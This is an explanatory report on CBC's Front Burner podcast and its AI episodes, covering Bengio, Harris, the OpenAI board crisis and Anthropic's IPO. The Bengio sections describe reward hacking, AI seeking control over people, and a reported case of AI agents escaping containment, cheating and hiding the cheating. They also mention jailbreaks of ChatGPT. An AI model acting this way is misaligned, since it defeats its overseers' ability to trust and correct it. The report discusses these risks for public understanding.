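# Jayme Poisson's Front Burner episodes on AI risk, OpenAI and regulation

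## Who is Jayme Poisson, and how does Front Burner work?

Jayme Poisson is a Canadian journalist who hosts *Front Burner*, a weekday news podcast from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), Canada's public broadcaster. CBC launched the show in October 2018 with Poisson as host. In most episodes, a guest explains one Canadian or foreign news story. ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text, first came up on *Front Burner* in December 2022, two weeks after the American company OpenAI released it. Since then, episodes have covered OpenAI and its products, the rules Canada might impose on the AI industry, and whether AI could threaten humanity.

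Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request, as ChatGPT does. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone can worry about generative AI because it gives false answers or does work that people were paid for, without believing that it endangers humanity. CBC made this distinction in its description of *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat* (2023), an interview with the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The description mentioned near-term dangers first, and then the conditions under which the technology might threaten humanity.

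### From newspaper reporter to host

Poisson came to the job from print, with no broadcasting experience. Allemang's *Guiding us through the hot story of the day* (2018) profiled her in McGill University's alumni magazine a few weeks after the launch, when she was 34. She graduated from McGill in 2006, backpacked through India and worked in Toronto as an editorial assistant at *Hello!*, a celebrity magazine, where she wrote mostly about royalty. Graduate study in journalism at Carleton University led to an internship at the *Toronto Star*. She covered the 2011 Egyptian revolution as an intern, and the paper then hired her permanently as an investigative reporter. She won awards for her reporting on mercury poisoning in Grassy Narrows First Nation, an Indigenous community in Ontario, and her feature about a "gender-free" baby named Storm became one of the *Star*'s most widely read articles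 ever.

Poisson had always thought of herself as a print reporter. She was drawn to audio during a business fellowship at the University of Chicago, when she became a devoted listener to explanatory podcasts. She told Allemang that news on a computer came at her fast and with interruptions, whereas she could listen to a podcast while doing chores or running and come away understanding a subject better.

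Making the podcast required different habits from newspaper reporting. Readers never hear a newspaper interview, so the reporter can speak loosely, double back, or stop a source mid-sentence to check the order of events. Poisson kept interrupting this way in the studio, and her producer took to shouting "Stop doing that!" into her earpiece. Scripts were harder than she had expected, because she had to read a tightly written introduction and still sound as if she were talking to a friend over coffee. A CBC veteran trained her, but she still winced at her own recordings and said, "I'm trying hard every day just to sound like myself."

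Poisson said her job was to "be open-minded and just ask smart people their position on complicated issues". She compared the daily interviews to her McGill courses in international politics, where few questions had easy answers. Her description fits explanatory interviews well but is less apt when the guest is a cabinet minister with a policy to defend, a case she does not discuss in the profile. Four years before ChatGPT existed, she named "technology and power" as a theme the team wanted to pursue on days without a breaking story. These remarks date from her first months as host, and eight years of daily interviews may well have changed how she works.

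### How an episode works

In 2018, episodes ran about 20 minutes, and CBC aimed the show at younger listeners who had given up on television and radio. The tone was deliberately informal. In the first week, the sportswriter Bruce Arthur left an interview to answer the door to trick-or-treaters, and the producers kept the interruption in.

By May 2026, CBC's *Front Burner* (2018) had 2,058 episodes, or roughly 880 hours of audio. The median episode was 24 minutes long, and most ran between 20 and 35 minutes. Recent episodes tend to be longer. Twelve of the twenty items listed for October 2026 lasted more than 29 minutes. In a 2025 blurb, CBC promoted the show as "Canada's number one news podcast", a claim that doesn't indicate how many people listen.

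Episodes usually cover one subject with one guest, but there are plenty of exceptions. Some have two guests or are documentaries. In April 2026 Poisson interviewed the economist Daron Acemoglu live at a summit on democracy, and CBC (2026) released the conversation as an ordinary episode. On weekends and holidays CBC often fills the feed with repeats or samples of its other podcasts. For example, "Artificial Intimacy", about people attached to chatbots, appeared in the feed on 30 May 2026, and CBC (2026) listed it as a "Weekend Listen". Its host was Victoria Hetherington, who hosts a separate CBC series called *Understood*.

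Guest hosts, who are also journalists, sometimes do the interview in Poisson's place. Jodie Martinson presented an episode on Russian mercenaries in January 2023, and that December a senior producer, Elaine Chau, interviewed the son of the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Jason Markusoff, a CBC journalist, presented *Front Burner*'s *ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooter* in February 2026. Alex Panetta, a former guest host, returned as a guest on CBC's *Is AI making you dumb?* (2026).

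### Reporters and participants

How far a listener can rely on an interview depends a good deal on the guest's relation to the story. When OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the guest on CBC's *Front Burner* was Steven Levy, editor at large of the technology magazine *Wired*. Levy neither sat on the board nor worked for the company. A reporter in that position works from documents and interviews with the people involved, can compare their accounts, and has no decision of his own to justify. But his knowledge is second-hand, and he may misjudge motives that the participants kept to themselves.

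Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, came on the show in June 2026 to discuss the national AI strategy his government had just released. He knows why the government made its choices, and he has every reason to present them well. An interviewer can ask Levy to explain what happened, but has to test Solomon's explanation as well. Listeners should treat what Solomon says as the government's case.

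CBC's AI episodes often feature reporters. In CBC (2023), the technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker explained the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Murad Hemmadi of *The Logic*, a Canadian business publication, has appeared at least twice, in CBC's *Canada’s bet on an AI boom* and *Where is AI headed in 2026?* (2026).

Many guests are neither detached reporters nor decision-makers. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and, in May 2023, was scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in the city. He had helped create the technology, and CBC's *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat* also introduced him as calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, so he spoke as both an expert and a campaigner. Tristan Harris, the guest on CBC's *The perils of unregulated AI*, left Google and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and he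 argues publicly that the industry is in a dangerous race. *Front Burner*'s *If AI is a bubble, what happens when it pops?* featured Paul Kedrosky, a partner in a venture capital firm and a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Journalists who appear as guests can also have a stake in the story. Yuval Abraham went on CBC's *Front Burner* in April 2024 to discuss his own investigation into the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Israel disputes parts of that investigation, so Abraham had findings to defend, unlike Levy, who was explaining a boardroom fight at someone else's company.

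### The AI episodes

The table lists the AI episodes that can be confirmed and a few that are only partly about AI. "Not named" means that CBC's published description gives no presenter, and "not confirmed" means that a detail has not been verified. Approximate dates are based on an episode's place in the running order or on events in its description. For instance, CBC's *Will AI agents take over the workplace?* came out no more than about a week after an essay on AI and jobs that spread widely online in February 2026. Where the exact title is not confirmed, the entry gives the subject. The entries on data centres and on the war with Iran are based on CBC's *Front Burner* descriptions from the spring of 2026.

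| Date | Episode | Guest | Guest's role | Presenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2022 | *AI art and text is getting smarter, what comes next?* | Will Knight | Senior writer, *Wired* | Not named |
| 24 February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Chris Stokel-Walker | Technology journalist | Not named |
| 8 May 2023 | *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat* | Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher, Université de Montréal and Mila | Not named |
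| 22 November 2023 | *Chaos at OpenAI: did profit and safety collide?* | Steven Levy | Editor at large, *Wired* | Not named |
| 8 April 2024 | *Israel accused of using AI to choose Gaza targets* | Yuval Abraham | Journalist who reported the investigation | Not named |
| 17 May 2024 | *Can you have a 'real' relationship with an AI?* | Jill Fellows | Philosophy instructor | Not named |
| Autumn 2025 | *Canada’s bet on an AI boom* | Murad Hemmadi | Reporter, *The Logic* | Not named |
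| 9 January 2026 | *Where is AI headed in 2026?* | Murad Hemmadi | Reporter, *The Logic* | Not named |
| February 2026 | *Will AI agents take over the workplace?* | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Late February 2026 | *ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooter* | Maggie Harrison Dupré | Senior staff writer, *Futurism* | Jason Markusoff (guest host) |
| Early March 2026 | AI in the war on Iran | Heidy Khlaaf | Chief AI scientist, AI Now Institute | Not named |
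| Late March 2026 | The cost of AI data centres | Ellen Thomas | Investigative reporter, *Business Insider* | Jayme Poisson |
| 1 April 2026 | *Is AI making you dumb?* | Alex Panetta | Journalist on sabbatical, studying AI | Not named |
| Early April 2026 | War propaganda, including AI-made videos | Nicholas Cull | Historian of propaganda, University of Southern California | Not named |
| 21 April 2026 | *Can liberal democracy be saved?* (partly on AI) | Daron Acemoglu | Economist, MIT | Jayme Poisson |
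| 3 June 2026 | *Wab Kinew takes on separatism and big-tech* (partly on technology regulation) | Wab Kinew | Premier of Manitoba | Not named |
| 5 June 2026 | *Minister defends Canada’s new AI strategy* | Evan Solomon | Federal minister of AI | Jayme Poisson |
| About 13 October 2026 | *Is AI inevitable? Jill Lepore says no* | Jill Lepore | Historian | Not confirmed |
| About 29 October 2026 | *Will Anthropic's IPO go boom or bust?* | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
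| Not confirmed | *If AI is a bubble, what happens when it pops?* | Paul Kedrosky | Investor and MIT research fellow | Not confirmed |
| Not confirmed | *The perils of unregulated AI* | Tristan Harris | Co-founder, Center for Humane Technology | Not confirmed |

The list is incomplete. It has no episodes between May 2024 and the autumn of 2025, from July to September 2026, or after October 2026, though the show may have covered AI in those months. In nine of the nineteen entries with a confirmed guest, the guest was a journalist.

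Only three entries list Poisson as presenter, but she almost certainly presented more. CBC's description of a 5 January 2023 episode, about a bill to make technology companies pay for news, mentions the law professor Michael Geist but no presenter. Geist wrote on his website that he had talked with "host Jayme Poisson". CBC often names stand-ins, as it did with Martinson and Markusoff, so Poisson probably presented most of the episodes marked "not named". However, this evidence is not enough to credit her with any particular one.

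### What show notes can and cannot establish

The evidence for these episodes is mainly show notes, the descriptions that CBC publishes with each episode, along with the guests' own work and primary documents. CBC also offers transcripts, but this report does not use them. Show notes are good evidence of what subject the producers chose, whom they invited and how they presented the story to prospective listeners, but much weaker evidence of the conversation itself. The notes for the 31-minute episode with Solomon list two topics, AI safety and potential job losses. Only the recording or a transcript could show how Poisson divided the time, which answers she pressed him on and what tone she took.

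Episode titles also need careful reading. Someone at CBC wrote "did profit and safety collide?" for the episode about Altman's dismissal, but the presenter may never have asked Levy that question, and the title is not evidence that Poisson has an opinion on the answer. A guest's books and articles establish in detail what the guest thinks about a subject, but not what the guest said on air.

CBC also edits some episodes after release. In April 2024, it removed an inaccurate anecdote from an interview with Frances Haugen, who had leaked internal documents from Facebook, and recorded the change in the show notes.

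## What has the show asked about AI as a threat to humanity?

*Front Burner* has taken up this question most directly in two interviews. On 8 May 2023, the show asked Yoshua Bengio what it would take for AI to threaten humanity. On 11 May 2026, in *The perils of unregulated AI*, it interviewed Tristan Harris, who argues that competition is pushing companies to build the technology recklessly. The two agree about a great deal, but Bengio worries mainly that people could lose control of an AI system, which could happen even to a company with no rivals. Harris's concern would remain even if no AI system ever developed a goal of its own.

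### The pause letter and Hinton's departure

Bengio came on the show about six weeks after signing *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It asked AI companies to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. Mila pointed out in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that the letter did not ask for an end to all AI development.

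In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio gave milder reasons for signing than the threat of human extinction. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He thought people were likely to misuse such tools in dangerous ways in the coming years, for example to spread political disinformation. He probably would not have signed a year earlier, but progress had since sped up unexpectedly, and he feared that the commercial competition ChatGPT had set off would make companies rush and abandon their habits of openness.

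Bengio thought there was only a slim hope of persuading the companies to pause, and none of the leading ones did. Six months would hardly have been enough to solve the technical problems he went on to describe, so the pause makes more sense as a way to give governments time to write laws. He suspected that many people inside the companies wanted those laws too, since the less cautious firms were gaining an advantage.

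Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in early May 2023, a week before the episode, so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He, Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton said he was "just sounding the alarm" at a time when nobody really knew what would happen. CBC mentioned his departure in the notes to the Bengio episode, but there is no known *Front Burner* interview with Hinton. The feature interview that CBC has promoted was on another of its shows, *Ideas*.

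### Bengio's argument about losing control

Later that month Bengio explained his reasoning in an essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He wrote that no such system existed and that the language models of the day had little or no ability to pursue goals on their own.

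The argument begins with the brain, which biologists regard as a machine. If researchers work out the principles by which it learns, they should be able to build a computer that learns as well as a person does. Such a computer would probably soon surpass people, because it could copy itself onto other machines, pool what all the copies learned, read the whole internet and use far more power. Bengio said a human brain uses about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 of the chips that train language models uses about a million.

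Engineers can already train systems to pursue goals through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for actions that bring it closer to a target. To reach a distant goal, the system has to work out intermediate steps, which its designers may not foresee. Control over its surroundings would help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek control without anyone asking it to. In Bengio's example, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the human population, because humans are the main obstacle and the instructions did not spell out what counted as harm.

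From this Bengio concluded that somebody could build a rogue AI once researchers understood how to make superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in all areas, though he did not claim that anybody would. The fastest route is deliberate misuse. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do usually lack the means. A nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise, but with a published recipe, a skilled person with enough computing power might be able to build a rogue AI. Existing safeguards had not impressed him, because within months of ChatGPT's release users had found prompts that got around its restrictions.

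A disaster could also happen by accident. A military might give a cyberwar system more autonomy to make it more effective, and the system might then treat people as obstacles to its mission. Or a system might find a way to collect its reward without doing the job, then put protecting that reward ahead of everything else. Bengio compared this with corporations. Society wants them to provide useful goods but gives them the cruder goal of making a profit within the law. Some companies then pollute because paying the fine is cheaper, or lobby to change the law.

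In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio wrote that superhuman abilities could be a few years or decades away, and that he would really like someone to convince him not to worry.

### What the sceptics answered

Two prominent sceptics, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. Mitchell objected to scenarios like the one in which an AI asked to fix the climate designs a deadly virus. She argued that a machine able to design such a virus would surely understand that nobody who made the request wanted people killed. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expected engineers to build safe objectives into AI and refine them gradually, as they had refined jet aircraft.

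The disagreement with LeCun was about more than how fast AI was improving. Bengio wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, submitted to the US Senate in July 2023, that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level abilities.

Mitchell's objection weakens the climate example, which depends on a brilliant machine misreading a simple request, but it does much less to weaken the comparison with corporations. A polluting company's lawyers understand what the law is for, and the company pollutes anyway because doing so is profitable. An AI system could likewise understand what people want and still pursue what its training rewarded. Bengio's essay offers a reply to LeCun's expectation that holds even if alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) is possible. If one laboratory learned to build safe systems, others would still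 have to use the method.

The essay also leaves out that, by the time a rogue system appeared, defenders would have powerful AI of their own. Bengio suggested in his FAQ that safe AI systems might help protect people, but it is still unclear whether defence would keep up with attack.

Later events have weakened the sceptics' case on one important point. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*) that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Subgoals that nobody asked for were mostly a thought experiment in 2023, but they had now appeared in leading companies' products. The incidents do not show that people would be unable to regain control of a much more capable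 system. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed an experienced technologist who knew about the incidents and still rejected the predictions of catastrophe.

### Bengio since the interview

By April 2025, Bengio was proposing a design as well as warning about the risks. His talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) described a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Developers could use it to monitor AI agents and limit what they do. The idea goes back to his 2023 essay, which argued that the safest AI would have no agency. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

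One difficulty with Scientist AI was that customers want agents, and it isn't one. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio said he had extended the design so that the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice. They also point out that leading models are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that a safe alternative might arrive too late to matter. The second criticism is harder for Bengio to answer, because better theory won't make up for a shortage of time and money. LawZero has made some progress on funding. According to Bengio, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026.

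Bengio's demands have also grown. In 2023 he asked companies to pause. At the Security Council he called for governments to license the most powerful AI as they do medicines and aviation, and to make liability insurance compulsory. He also called for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control. Three weeks later, he and Hinton backed an open letter that also called for AI security breaches to be made public, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

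In between, Bengio wrote the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to ask the companies' employees to quit. In it, he admitted that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. This is a fair warning to researchers at AI companies, but it also applies to Bengio, who now runs an organisation whose funding depends on governments taking the danger seriously.

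In the same essay, he said he did not expect regulation to arrive in time, but he was hopeful about technology and had "never been more confident" that AI could remain under human control. He was still warning the public that November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### Harris's argument about the race

CBC's notes for the Harris episode begin with recent polls showing that Canadians were increasingly concerned about AI. They then mention an AI race with few guardrails and workers whose jobs now include AI whether they like it or not.

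Harris argues that competition gives AI companies a reason to release models before safety testing is finished, even if their leaders would rather wait. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs six more months of testing. Neither would lose ground to the other if both waited, but a company that waited alone would lose customers and investors, and the public would still be exposed to its rival's inadequately tested model. On the podcast *Talk Easy*, Harris said companies were deploying a powerful and poorly understood technology "under the maximum incentive to cut corners on safety". He discussed the same race in GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025). In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (September 2026), he described the race as a contest between countries and billionaires' egos as well as companies, though he still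 saw some reason for optimism.

Some people who have worked at the companies agree with him. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that every leading company underinvests in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic makes the Claude models and presents itself as especially concerned with safety, so the charge carries some weight. Still, it is one former employee's judgement, and it does not measure how much testing the companies skipped.

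The companies reply that if one of them stops alone, a less careful competitor will take the lead. American companies make this argument about China and about one another. It is a good reason for a single company not to stop, but it doesn't count against rules that bind all of them, and it is weaker against an international agreement than against a national law.

Bengio rejects the reply. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely, so it makes little difference who builds it first. He also told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose. But his first point assumes that loss of control is a serious possibility. Someone who expects the systems to stay under control has good reason to care who builds them.

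Bengio had worried about competition from the start. Ten days after the *Front Burner* interview, Bove (2023) reported in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens* that Bengio had described it as a vicious circle. In the rogue AI essay, Bengio added that competition would favour more autonomous systems because they learn faster and deceive people better. But he and Harris are describing different problems. If every company agreed to slow down, the pressure to cut corners would ease, but nobody would yet know how to make a superintelligent system safe.

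### Whether sceptics had a turn

*Front Burner* has interviewed several critics of the AI industry, but none of the confirmed guests came on to argue that fears of human extinction are mistaken. Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, probably came closest. In an episode on 12 August 2024, Marx explained the industry's repeated cycles of hype and its preference for shareholder value over good products. On 17 November 2025, the investor Paul Kedrosky discussed how companies were financing the AI boom, and CBC presented the danger as a financial bubble. Neither subject settles whether AI is safe, since a company can lose money on a dangerous product.

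The title of Jill Lepore's October 2026 episode included the question "Is AI inevitable?" and her answer, no. Her answer challenges the companies' account of the race, and Bengio had said much the same to the Security Council a few weeks earlier.

A sceptic may have appeared in an episode missing from the known list. The list's gaps include September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

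## How has the show covered OpenAI and its chatbots?

*Front Burner* aired *The AI chatbot: friend or foe?* on 24 February 2023, ten weeks before Yoshua Bengio came on the show to warn about AI's dangers. The guest was Chris Stokel-Walker, who wrote for the *Guardian*'s technology newsletter. The episode was about the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI. More than a million people joined the waiting list, according to CBC's *The AI chatbot* (2023), but some early testers soon reported disturbing conversations that reminded them of films about sentient machines.

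In the best-known exchange, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next, based on the conversation so far and the text it learned from. That text includes many stories about machines that become conscious and fall in love, and Roose had steered the conversation towards the chatbot's hidden desires. Replies that resemble science fiction are therefore poor evidence that a machine has feelings. Microsoft found that long conversations tended to lead to strange replies, and within days it limited each conversation to five questions.

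### Chatbots and their users

On 17 May 2024, *Front Burner* invited the philosophy instructor Jill Fellows to discuss AI companions. OpenAI had just released promotional videos in which a new ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, talked aloud with users and sounded like a person. In its description of the episode, CBC asked whether anyone could have a meaningful relationship with a computer program, and whether people would want to trust a technology company with that relationship.

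The question about trust matters even to someone who is certain that chatbots feel nothing. People can grow attached to a program that its owner can change or take away. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Users who missed GPT-4o protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

In the 1 April 2026 episode, Alex Panetta, a former CBC Washington correspondent on sabbatical to study AI, talked about how he used the technology in his own life and what it might do to critical thinking. CBC's description ended with the question of whether AI would "make us all dumber". Panetta had once guest-hosted the show, so the episode was more like a conversation between colleagues than an interview with an outside expert.

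We can't answer that question from one person's habits, and the research so far is only suggestive. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking. But the participants were describing their own effort on particular tasks, and thinking less about a task doesn't necessarily mean losing the ability to think about it.

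The three interviews moved from a chatbot's behaviour to its effects on its users. By the time Panetta appeared, the show had also covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use of ChatGPT.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

CBC's *Chaos at OpenAI: did profit and safety collide?* (22 November 2023, 22 minutes) asked why a board "tasked with keeping AI in check" had just fired Sam Altman, and who controlled the technology. The guest, Steven Levy, was well informed, having published a long feature about the company, "What OpenAI Really Wants", in *Wired* two months earlier.

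The firing is hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual structure. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Large AI models turned out to need far more computing power than donations could buy, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit business that could take investors' money. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest of them, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

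OpenAI's investors could not elect or replace its directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. The non-profit's board controlled the business, and its duty was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefited humanity. OpenAI's stated goal is to build AGI, which is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. That November, Mathew Ingram wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) that Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion. Microsoft owned part of the business but had no seat on the board, and the directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive without asking it.

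The board had six members at the time, three of whom ran OpenAI. They were Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. The board had not replaced three other directors who left earlier in the year, so four votes were enough to remove Altman.

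On Friday 17 November Altman was in Las Vegas for the Formula One Grand Prix. *Artificial* (2024), a *Wall Street Journal* podcast series, describes how he opened his laptop in his hotel room for a video call and found four directors waiting. Sutskever told him he was fired and gave almost no explanation. In its public statement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example. Brockman quit the same day.

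Over the weekend it looked as if Altman might return, according to The New York Times' *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman*. On the night of Sunday 19 November, Microsoft hired him to lead a new AI group instead. The board chose Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's second interim chief executive in three days. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing.

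OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, that Altman would return. It was already Wednesday in Toronto, and *Front Burner* released its interview with Levy that day. CBC's notes mention the firing but not the return, so Levy probably recorded the interview before the deal. If so, OpenAI had already reversed the firing he was explaining by the time many listeners heard him.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although he had also voted to fire Altman, and was joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman lost their seats, and the new board promised an investigation. That December, Altman said on the comedian Trevor Noah's podcast that being fired would help him respond better when people blamed him for jobs lost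 to AI (Mollman, 2023, *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him*).

### Why the board did it

The directors' silence led to speculation. Reuters reported that a research advance called Q*, which could apparently do basic mathematics, might have played a part, but other sources doubted this. CJR also described a quarrel over a paper in which Toner had discussed the risks of AI research. Altman reportedly thought the paper was too hard on OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, and he allegedly tried to get Toner off the board. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thought the whole drama "came from trying to slow down AI".

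Toner denied that when she resigned, writing that the directors had acted because they could not supervise the company properly, not to slow its work. The programmer Simon Willison reached a similar view from outside. He said he could not understand the firing for three days, then traced it to years of fighting among the directors, which had mattered much less before ChatGPT made the company important.

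Later evidence mostly supports Toner's account. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material, however, came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

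*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises another account, by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, of the accusations and shifting alliances behind the firing. She reports an incident especially relevant to CBC's title, in which Altman said that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from a safety review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied telling Altman this. If Hagey is right, the directors' complaint about honesty was also about safety, because they could hardly judge whether a model was safe to release if the chief executive misreported the checks.

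OpenAI gave a different answer in March 2024, when it published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers found that the board had fired Altman over a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required it. He rejoined the board that month. The summary deserves some weight because WilmerHale interviewed the former directors and read thousands of documents, but OpenAI commissioned the work and never published a full report. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, an investigative journalist, said the public had never definitively understood the alleged evidence against Altman. He also said people inside the company felt that some things had been covered up or deliberately left undocumented.

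CBC's question, "did profit and safety collide?", fits Altman's return better than his dismissal. No good evidence has emerged that the directors fired him to stop a profitable but dangerous product. After they fired him, though, financial pressures weakened their position. Microsoft offered the staff jobs, and many employees had been hoping to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board had full legal control of OpenAI, but the company could not survive without its staff. The staff letter alleged that during the crisis the board suggested to managers that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the non-profit's duty, but it had no chance of persuading 770 employees to stay.

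Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had just lost their board seats, and their clumsy handling of the firing also helped Altman win. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors and took a stake of about 26 per cent.

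### Karen Hao on what OpenAI costs

*Front Burner* returned to OpenAI on 6 August 2025 with technology journalist Karen Hao. Her interview covered ten years of the company's history, while Levy's had covered only a few days. CBC's *Inside OpenAI’s zealous pursuit of AI dominance* (2025) began with Altman's original pitch to Musk, which compared the project to the American race to build an atomic bomb. The description then listed the company's "human and environmental impacts" as a topic.

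Hao's book, *Empire of AI*, came out in May 2025 and drew on interviews with more than 260 people, according to Big Think. It compares OpenAI to a colonial empire that takes other people's resources and labour and justifies this by promising to improve humanity. Hao reported on workers in Kenya who had read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter such material out of its products. She also went to Chile, where communities were resisting planned data centres that would use their fresh water. Democracy Now! focused on both stories in its own interview with her, *Empire of AI* (2026). In a review quoted in *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), the legal scholar Tim Wu called the book "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley".

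Hao is also sceptical of AGI as a goal. She told Drilled, a climate journalism outlet, that scientists have no agreed definition of human intelligence, so executives can define AGI however suits them at the time. She said Altman presents it to Congress as a cure for cancer and a solution to climate change. Her objection makes the old board's position look even weaker, because directors who must ensure that AGI benefits humanity need some idea of what it is.

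The colonial comparison is looser than Hao's reporting, because empires seized land and labour by force while OpenAI mostly relies on contracts, although poor workers may have little power to refuse them. Hao also had to correct the book's water figure for a data centre Google had planned near Santiago, after the writer Andy Masley pointed out that it was far too high. The error weakens one of the book's most striking environmental claims but doesn't affect her reporting from Kenya. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* noted that Hao also explores what AI could do for scientific discovery.

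Sixteen days after Hao's appearance, *Front Burner* interviewed Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, about the futures that technology billionaires imagine. According to CBC's description, Altman was stockpiling land, gas masks and gold in case rogue AI led to disaster. When Paul Kedrosky appeared on the show that November, *Front Burner* cited comments from OpenAI as one reason for the renewed fear of an AI bubble.

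*Will Anthropic's IPO go boom or bust?*, from late October 2026, was also about money. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. *Front Burner*'s description paired the company's sudden popularity with its slogan about putting "safety at the frontier". Anthropic had filed for the offering in June, after investors valued it at nearly $1 trillion. WNYC's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou* treated the company's ethical image as a successful marketing campaign. By 20 November the offering had broken records, and Roose and Newton (2026) were looking back in *Machine Gods* to when fewer than 200 employees shared a cramped office and treated business as an afterthought.

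### CBC's lawsuit against OpenAI

CBC is suing OpenAI. It filed the claim in Ontario in November 2024 with the *Toronto Star*, Metroland, Postmedia, the *Globe and Mail* and The Canadian Press, according to Osman's *The OpenAI Copyright Lawsuit*. Torstar owns both the *Star* and Metroland, so the owner of Poisson's former newspaper is on the same side as CBC, her current employer.

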